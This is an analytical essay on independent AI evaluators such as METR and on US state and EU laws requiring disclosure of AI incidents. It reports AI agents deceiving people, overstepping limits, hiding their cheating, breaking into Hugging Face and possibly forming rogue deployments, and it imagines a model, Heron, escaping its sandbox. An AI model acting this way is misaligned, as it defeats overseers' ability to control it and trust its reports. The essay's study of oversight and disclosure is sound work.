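Outsiders cannot easily verify what a laboratory writes about its internal models, and the laboratory has some good reasons not to publish all its evidence. Independent evaluators can help by examining the confidential evidence, promising to protect it, and publishing their conclusions, so that the public can rely on someone other than the laboratory.

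Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for accepting this bargain. Anthropic wants to be accountable to the public, but some of what it knows could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. It hopes that evaluators will come to understand its systems about as well as it does. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, made several such bargains in 2026, and their terms differed a good deal.

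### The terms

METR's access ranged from reading a single document to working in Anthropic's offices. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of that report. To assess Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days to run a few tests of its own. In October, six METR staff began working inside Anthropic on company equipment. They have almost the same access to the company's tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

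An evaluator who has only the company's documents can check whether its argument follows from the evidence, while one who can search the company's systems may also find evidence that nobody thought to hand over.

Editorial control is the power to change or stop what an evaluator publishes. Jurkovic and colleagues worked under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto their review. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic could also edit METR's draft summary of the Mythos 5.1 assessment before METR approved the final text. Even an unused veto can do harm, because evaluators may soften a draft to avoid it. Readers also can't know how many reviews a company has stopped. According to 春夏冬, the October agreement gives Anthropic no veto over METR's risk analyses.

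Anthropic can still make METR redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Redaction is milder than a veto, but it can leave a conclusion with little visible support. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR had the right in return to tell readers whether the company had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Without that right, readers might mistake a heavily redacted report for a complete one.

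METR accepts no payment for this work. Its money comes mostly from foundations and other donors, along with the AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts a lot of free tokens, the units in which those companies charge for using their models.

The evaluator has to keep secrets in return. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. Sharing secrets with an evaluator still gives thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public AI models in March and, in May, tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information,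 but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security afterwards.

### Inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' written reasoning. They also gave METR private information about how they used these models and what had gone wrong.

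METR studied whether AI agents working inside a company could deliberately cause harm there, particularly through a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running by themselves without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Less than two months after the report was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

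METR tested the agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They did much worse when they needed to be stealthy, use strategic judgement or predict what an opponent would do.

To assess motive, METR looked at incidents, including some that the companies had reported to it privately. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken drastic action to gain lasting power outside an artificial scenario. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and a determined attacker could fool it.

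The companies could keep non-public facts out of the published version but, according to backlist, had no editorial control over it, so they could not rewrite METR's opinions. METR thought its broad access had let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats it had needed in earlier projects. It also preferred periodic assessments of a whole company, like this one, to assessments of a single model on the day of its release.

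### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

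METR first estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It compared how quickly their scores on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rose before and after October 2025. The result depends quite heavily on the method of analysis.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
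| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

A pace of 1.9 means nearly two years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. The interval beside it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about which models to include. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. Brinsa reports that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so readers have no strong reason to prefer the middle of the range.

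Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

The overall judgement also rests on evidence other than benchmarks. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (those with a clear goal and a result that someone can grade). At 1.3 times the old pace, twelve months would bring about 16 months' worth of progress, compared with three years' worth at 3 times the old pace.

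METR then looked for the cause of the change and confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. Factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought that hiring had contributed most. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, but it considered that figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on one. If the 80% is right and the contributions add together, Anthropic would have been moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

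In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave these polls very little weight. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. But an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run, and the result may be useless.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some items were hard to describe without revealing confidential information.

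In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the access was worth the redactions, though he would have liked fewer of them. He particularly regretted the redaction of METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further, such as a shortage of chips. By his summary, one of the report's central conclusions was that METR had observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. That may be the most alarming claim in the assessment, and readers can't see the analysis behind it.

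Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to Brinsa, he admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

### Two versions of one risk report

METR also read both versions of the risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported in August that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast.

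Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Brinsa describes Anthropic's central estimate as just below two, and more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

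The public wording was accurate as a best guess, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic suspected the true figure was lower. But it would have been just as accurate for a factor of 1.3, so a reader could reasonably have assumed a comfortable margin. The private report shows that Anthropic did not think it had one. Commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for the omission, because knowing that Anthropic was unsure whether its factor was above or below two would not help a competitor train a better model.

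In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The public read this on 5 November, about twelve weeks after reading the reassuring version.

### Believing a verdict without the evidence

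Suppose a reader thinks the imaginary model Heron is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an evaluator then clears it for internal use. If this evaluator clears 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, the reader should now put the chance that Heron is safe at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%. A more lenient evaluator might clear 95% of safe models and 80% of unsafe ones, in which case the same verdict should raise the reader's estimate to only about 54%.

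Both evaluators might publish the same sentence, but one verdict is stronger evidence because that evaluator would probably have objected if Heron had been unsafe. Nobody can measure how often real evaluators would object, so readers have to judge from the terms of the agreement and the evaluator's past behavior.

METR has a fairly good record of objecting. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that automated research posed a very low risk. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support it. It found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no in a survey of 16 employees. It also criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR did not lose its access over these objections.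 In August, Anthropic gave it access for eleven weeks.

METR's reviews have also had limits. The February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR found the report's argument weak but did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the public version.

Readers of the November assessment can reasonably believe that METR's staff honestly reached the conclusions they published, and that nothing in the redacted material changed their minds. That doesn't mean the hidden evidence settles the matter. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert with the same files might therefore have arrived at 1.5 or 2.5.

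Some of the conclusions also deserve more trust than others. The published benchmark analysis gives some support to the claim that Anthropic has sped up, although only weakly at the low end of its range. The claims about AI's share of the speed-up and about bottlenecks depend more on what METR saw in private. Mowshowitz took METR to be hinting that the private evidence made a stronger case than the published evidence. He may be right, but such a hint is more informative to readers who already trust METR. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the full report, which would at least let elected officials check METR's reasoning.

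METR itself conceded that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

### Publishing evidence or auditing claims

METR had proposed a more open arrangement in October. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* sets out three questions about AI development inside companies that METR thinks the public needs more evidence on, and explains how developers could work with METR to produce and share that evidence.

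The first question is what a developer's internal incidents reveal about its models, and whether training may have suppressed signs of something worse. A laboratory that trains a model to stop doing whatever its monitors catch will see fewer incidents, but the drop doesn't show whether the model became better behaved or learned to misbehave in ways the monitors miss. The second question is whether the agents could do serious harm inside the company without getting caught. The third is how much automation is speeding up improvements in the models' abilities, which METR was already studying at Anthropic.

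Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a general argument for this approach a few weeks earlier, in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a definite claim and a standard to check it against, and she finds neither for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove, nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a test of its values because it learned in training to game the test.

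She therefore wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, who form hypotheses about a risk, look for evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they could read the evidence and disagree with the evaluators' judgement on difficult questions.

Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another, which is hard to do in private for social and legal reasons. Scientists outside the industry, who gain less from moving fast than company employees do, could help write safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. The third benefit addresses the problem with Heron, because readers can see from a published investigation how hard its authors looked.

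She accepts that perfect openness is impossible. In their report on the Hugging Face break-in, she and her colleagues described their methods but did not publish their code or prompts. Still, she thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Nobody could say the same of the November assessment, which METR published six weeks after her article.

The difference between the two reports shows a problem with her first benefit. The public gains when companies copy a competitor's good method for monitoring agents, but it may be worse off when they copy a way to double the speed of research. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions, though it also has a commercial interest in keeping such methods secret. There is therefore a much stronger case for publishing evidence about safeguards than evidence about acceleration. But the public also needs to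 know how fast research is accelerating to judge how urgent the safeguards are.

Other researchers would rather build a system of audits. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, and his co-authors published *Frontier AI Auditing*. Under their proposal, third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information would rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper argues that public transparency alone is not enough, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

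Four proposed "AI Assurance Levels" are meant to show readers how far they can trust an audit. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to what outside evaluators do now. At levels 2 and 3, auditors get more access and rely less on what the company tells them. At level 4, verification is continuous and should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Rival countries would need that sort of assurance before they relied on a treaty. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer who tried to game the review, which puts those practices far below level 4.

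A level is useful to people who will never read the evidence. A legislator could have seen from the levels that Anthropic's ten-day arrangement for Mythos 5.1 and its eleven-week arrangement for the November assessment were not equally thorough. But some body has to award the levels, and the public would have to trust it too. Some bills would have governments license private verifiers, which would give the state at least part of that job.

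Cotra's objection to audits is strongest for claims like "this model is safe enough to do AI research by itself", for which there is no agreed test. Many useful claims are much simpler. Anthropic believed that its test machines were offline and that the filters on its contractor platforms would block help with biological weapons. Both beliefs were false, and an auditor could have discovered this in an afternoon without any science of how people lose control of AI. For such claims, whether anyone checks matters more than whether the company chooses an audit or publication. A competent auditor would find the open connection, while publishing enough detail about the network for the public to find it might also help an attacker.

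An audit of the harder claims risks giving official approval to one group's opinion. Until experts agree on standards that an auditor could apply, evaluators would do better to publish the evidence they can and state clearly what they had to leave out, as METR did in November.

### Dependence, pay and numbers

Evaluators see only what companies let them see. METR's website lists fifteen model evaluations, twelve of which it carried out in partnership with the developer. The other three covered models that anyone can download, from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. Outsiders cannot download an internal model, so a laboratory can shut out an evaluator it dislikes by refusing to work with it.

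A laboratory can also cooperate selectively. OpenAI asked METR to look at only one week of the Hugging Face case, which left out the early warnings. Anthropic could turn down requests during the November assessment. Its agreement with METR is voluntary, and future managers under more financial pressure might not renew it on the same terms. An evaluator who knows this has a reason to be tactful, though METR's record suggests it has mostly resisted doing so.

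Money is less of a worry with METR than it might be with other evaluators. Anthropic has promised to choose evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition, though it gets free tokens that it could not easily afford to buy, and its staff inside Anthropic work on Anthropic's computers. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a large consulting firm. A consulting firm normally charges its clients, and one that wants more work from the AI industry has a reason not to upset the companies it evaluates. A fee from the company does not necessarily corrupt an evaluation, but it gives readers more reason to suspect leniency, which makes the published evidence more important.

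Companies can benefit from alarming findings as well as reassuring ones. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR's findings appeared while Anthropic was preparing for its first public sale of shares. A finding that a company is improving its products twice as fast as before may attract investors even if it alarms regulators. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, so this is not evidence that it skewed the result. But a company's willingness to publish an alarming finding is weaker evidence of candour than it seems.

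Test results from any evaluator also mean less when models can recognise that they are being tested.

The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest problem to solve. A statement in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. They struggle to build tests fast enough, read all of developers' safety claims, and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments want. In 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, assessed the internal agents of four companies, investigated the worst known incident at OpenAI, and tested new models before their release.

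When so many judgements come from one organisation, everyone who relies on them shares its blind spots. METR's team had not expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research substantially. This surprised Mowshowitz, who thought the companies' own statements had made the speed-up obvious. METR rightly changed its mind when it saw the evidence, but a second group with different expectations might have looked for the speed-up earlier.

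Anthropic is in early discussions with several more potential evaluators, including Hugging Face, which has already had to investigate one laboratory's agents from the outside. Irene Solaiman, who leads Hugging Face's policy work, stressed that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders cannot repeat most of the November assessment because they lack the redacted data. A second evaluator with the same access could, and the public would learn a good deal from whether the two agreed, without seeing any of Anthropic's secrets. But METR needed eleven weeks to answer one question at one company, and during those weeks Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

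## What does the law require AI laboratories to disclose?

Evaluators need a laboratory's permission, but legislators can require disclosure, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that require it of AI developers. Much of this information goes only to a government office, which must keep it confidential, so a laboratory can obey these laws while the public learns very little about the models it uses internally.

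California's SB 53 was the first of the American laws. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a policy of "trust but verify", in which companies would publish more, outsiders would test the companies' claims, and the state would protect whistleblowers and collect reports of harm. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025.

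New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the March 2026 amendments aligned it with California's law. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes.

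### The rules side by side

The table draws on the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the amended RAISE bill from the New York State Legislature, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European column combines the AI Act with its Code of Practice, using the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
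|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, for models at least partly developed or used in New York | As in California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
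| What the public gets | A safety framework; a report with each release | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to deal with risk |
| What only an authority gets | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | The same | The same | Full model reports; incident reports |
| Does internal deployment count? | Yes, in the framework and the confidential summaries | Yes, likewise | Yes, likewise | Yes, but the model report is due only when the model goes on the market |
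| Which authority | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency; incidents also go to the Attorney General | The European AI Office |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

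In all three states, a developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about an incident that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the listed fines apply only to those above it.

The European Code is voluntary. Companies can follow it to meet the AI Act's requirements or choose another way, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act itself requires companies to report serious incidents, as the European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) confirms, but only "without undue delay". The deadlines in the table come from the Code.

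The fines also differ. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue could be fined up to $1 million for a violation in California and up to $600 million in Europe.

### What the public learns and what officials learn

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model in internal use evades oversight. With each new release, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can meet this second requirement.

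SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer need not publish a report on a model it uses only internally. It must instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from public records requests. Californians can read how a laboratory plans to assess the danger of its internal models, but the law gives them no right to see its conclusions.

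The laboratory's staff start working with the imaginary model Heron on 16 March, and the public report is due on 27 April, when the laboratory gives the model a limited release. The law requires no public statement about Heron during those six weeks. The first quarterly summary that covers it might reach the Office of Emergency Services as late as June. If the laboratory never released Heron, it would never have to publish a report on it.

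The officials may not learn much either. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what a developer must disclose about internal deployment. In its summary, a company could give the share of training changes that a human expert reviews, or it could write two paragraphs stating that it considers the risk low.

California's legislators justified the secrecy by saying that such reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of a gap in a laboratory's monitoring, but a weaker one to withhold the whole summary, especially since SB 53 already has a less restrictive rule for the documents that developers publish. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents if they describe and justify each redaction as far as they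 safely can and keep the original for five years. The state could have applied the same rule to the summaries.

Confidential reports are most useful when the official who reads them can act on them. The Office of Emergency Services can prepare for an emergency and pass incident reports to legislators, the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 does not let it stop a laboratory from using a model. CalMatters (2025) reported that even the copies that reach legislators may be redacted to protect what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report on incidents, but its figures will be anonymous and combined.

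New York and Illinois have copied most of this arrangement, although a developer in either state needs the authority's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. From 2028, Illinois will also require each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of its report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers the developer's compliance with its own framework, including the parts on internal use, so the public will have a legal right to an outsider's opinion on this for the first time. But a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. The company also pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result.

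European officials should be the best informed. A company that follows the Code gives the AI Office its full model report, redacted only where national security laws require it. The report includes at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It also describes how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models to do so. This is much more than California's officials receive. But the Code calls for a public summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so European citizens have a weaker claim to a published report than Californians do.

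A public framework also lets outsiders see when a company breaks its commitments. In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for the danger of losing control of a model. Under SB 53, failing to follow one's own framework is itself a violation. Only the Attorney General can sue, and an accusation is not a finding, but the Midas Project could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it had published. Nobody outside the government can make that comparison for the quarterly summaries.

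Making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 partly addresses this by listing ten subjects that a framework must cover and by requiring a company that materially changes its framework to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

### One break-in under four laws

Suppose that on 9 March, a week into its tests, Heron escapes from its sandbox and copies another company's customer records. Nobody is hurt, and repairing the damage costs $2 million. The laboratory discovers the break-in on 10 March. All four laws are fully in force, and the laboratory is large enough for them to apply and has signed the European Code.

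| Law | Is a report due? | To whom? | By when? | Would the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services | 25 March, if due | No |
| New York | Probably not | The office in the Department of Financial Services | 13 March, if due | No |
| Illinois | Probably not | The emergency agency and the Attorney General | 13 March, if due | No |
| European Union | Probably yes | The AI Office | 15 March | No |

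The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. The definition covers four kinds of event, including unauthorised access to a model's parameters that results in death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Heron's break-in cost roughly one five-hundredth of that amount.

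Only the remaining kind might apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a "materially increased catastrophic risk" and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If Heron had falsified its logs to hide the break-in, the laboratory might have to report it, because a hacking test is not obviously designed to provoke deception. But the laboratory would be the first to judge whether the risk of catastrophe had increased, and it could easily decide that the risk had not.

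California's officials faced this question after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). Sixteen days later, OpenAI and METR revealed that the agents had been trying to hide their cheating. That evidence makes deception harder to rule out, but the state would still have to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

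The European rules fit the case much better. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. The first report must describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. A company that had not signed the Code could dispute the five-day deadline. Although the Code covers development before a model goes on the market, a laboratory might also argue that a research model it never intends to sell falls outside the Act.

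The public would not see Heron's report under any of these laws. Their incident rules also don't require the laboratory to tell the company that Heron broke into, and Hugging Face had to find its intruders by itself. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, might require the laboratory to tell the company.

Every deadline also starts when the developer discovers the incident, or learns enough to suspect one. Anthropic's January break-in, which its staff found only in August, could have stayed unreported for seven months without anyone missing a deadline. The European Code comes closest to dealing with this, because it commits companies to tracking relevant information before an incident happens. None of the state laws requires a laboratory to read through its test records.

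State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the gap in California's law a mistake, according to Pho. OpenAI also wants the law strengthened, The Next Web reported in August (*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in implementing SB 53 to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York and Illinois have already copied California's definition, so their laws have the same gap.

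Legislators could close the gap by listing unauthorised access to somebody else's computers as an incident. A lower threshold would bring in far more reports, and a small state office could struggle to read them when companies are already investigating tens of thousands of events. The Code sensibly addresses this by letting a company combine similar incidents in one report.

### Employees who speak up

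Since no law requires a laboratory to look for incidents, a worried employee may be the only person who would report one. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting that the company has broken the law or poses a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell the person who made the report each month what they have done about it.

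These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer who builds training software and notices something alarming may not be covered. "Illusion" is a little strong, because California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a legal violation. But that law helps them less when the danger is legal, and an incident like the one at Hugging Face was apparently legal under SB 53. The narrow definition of an incident therefore also weakens the whistleblower rules.

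SB 53 protects the employees it covers only when they report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not protect someone who talks to the press, as Reuters' sources on the German wiki did.

Illinois has almost the same rules, while New York's final law left out whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In Europe, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter found existing protections too limited and urged the AI Office to open a channel for AI whistleblowers that would accept anonymous reports.

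### Proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, no federal law required AI developers to disclose incidents, a gap that former laboratory researchers have complained about. Three major proposals were before Congress, but none had passed. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

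Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so the company that Heron broke into could claim its $2 million back. Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028.

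Trahan had earlier worked with the Republican Jay Obernolte on another discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, published on 4 June 2026. It proposed that a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, license private organisations to verify that frontier models are safe. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the government would decide what counts as safe enough, and the licensed verifiers would test the models with their own tools. If a verifier found that a model broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, it would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to stop the company.

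Fathom, which has spent two years developing this idea, argues that government cannot keep up with AI and that companies cannot be trusted to evaluate themselves. It compares a verifier's work to a crash test and an audit of a company's documents to a paperwork check. By that standard, Illinois's audits mostly check paperwork. Fathom also considers OpenAI's proposal weaker than the draft, because under it developers would hire their own auditors and the government would only advise.

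Supporters of approval before release can point out that a published report gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous product. The best argument for evaluators inside companies is that they can watch a model during training and internal use, which approval at release would miss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a similar combination in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training.

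Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". In regulatory capture, an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Sacks was attacking only Amodei's plan, but the bills have much in common with it. His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic and OpenAI both now ask for stricter rules and can pay for lawyers and test teams more easily than a new company can.

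The charge is strongest against licences and approvals, because a regulator that depends on the largest companies for expertise may come to share their views, and a slow approval can ruin a small firm. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would help, but it would not protect a new company that grew past it. The charge is weakest against a duty to publish, which costs less and gives critics and competitors material to use against the company that publishes. Secret reports to a regulator probably make capture easier, because only the regulator and the company can tell whether the regulator has done its job.

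None of the three mechanisms informs the public by itself. In Fathom's account, the verifiers alert attorneys general. An official could approve a model, or an evaluator could spend a year inside a laboratory, without publishing anything. Congress would have to require publication of the findings, with whatever redactions it thought necessary.

### Promises between countries

National laws also leave gaps when risks cross borders. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. These alerts could help a company in one country defend itself against a model being tested in another. But The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI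 and Anthropic signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

Britain wants to go further when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Its proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach the main countries missing from Paris. Countries would still need national laws to enforce it, and Britain has no dedicated AI law.

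## Has disclosure changed conduct in other fields?

Laws that require AI laboratories to disclose information rest on the hope that disclosure will change what the laboratories do. Biologists, medical researchers and factory owners have worked under similar requirements, some for decades, with mixed results. These results are hard to interpret because governments usually introduced disclosure alongside other rules.

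### Gene splicing in Cambridge, Massachusetts

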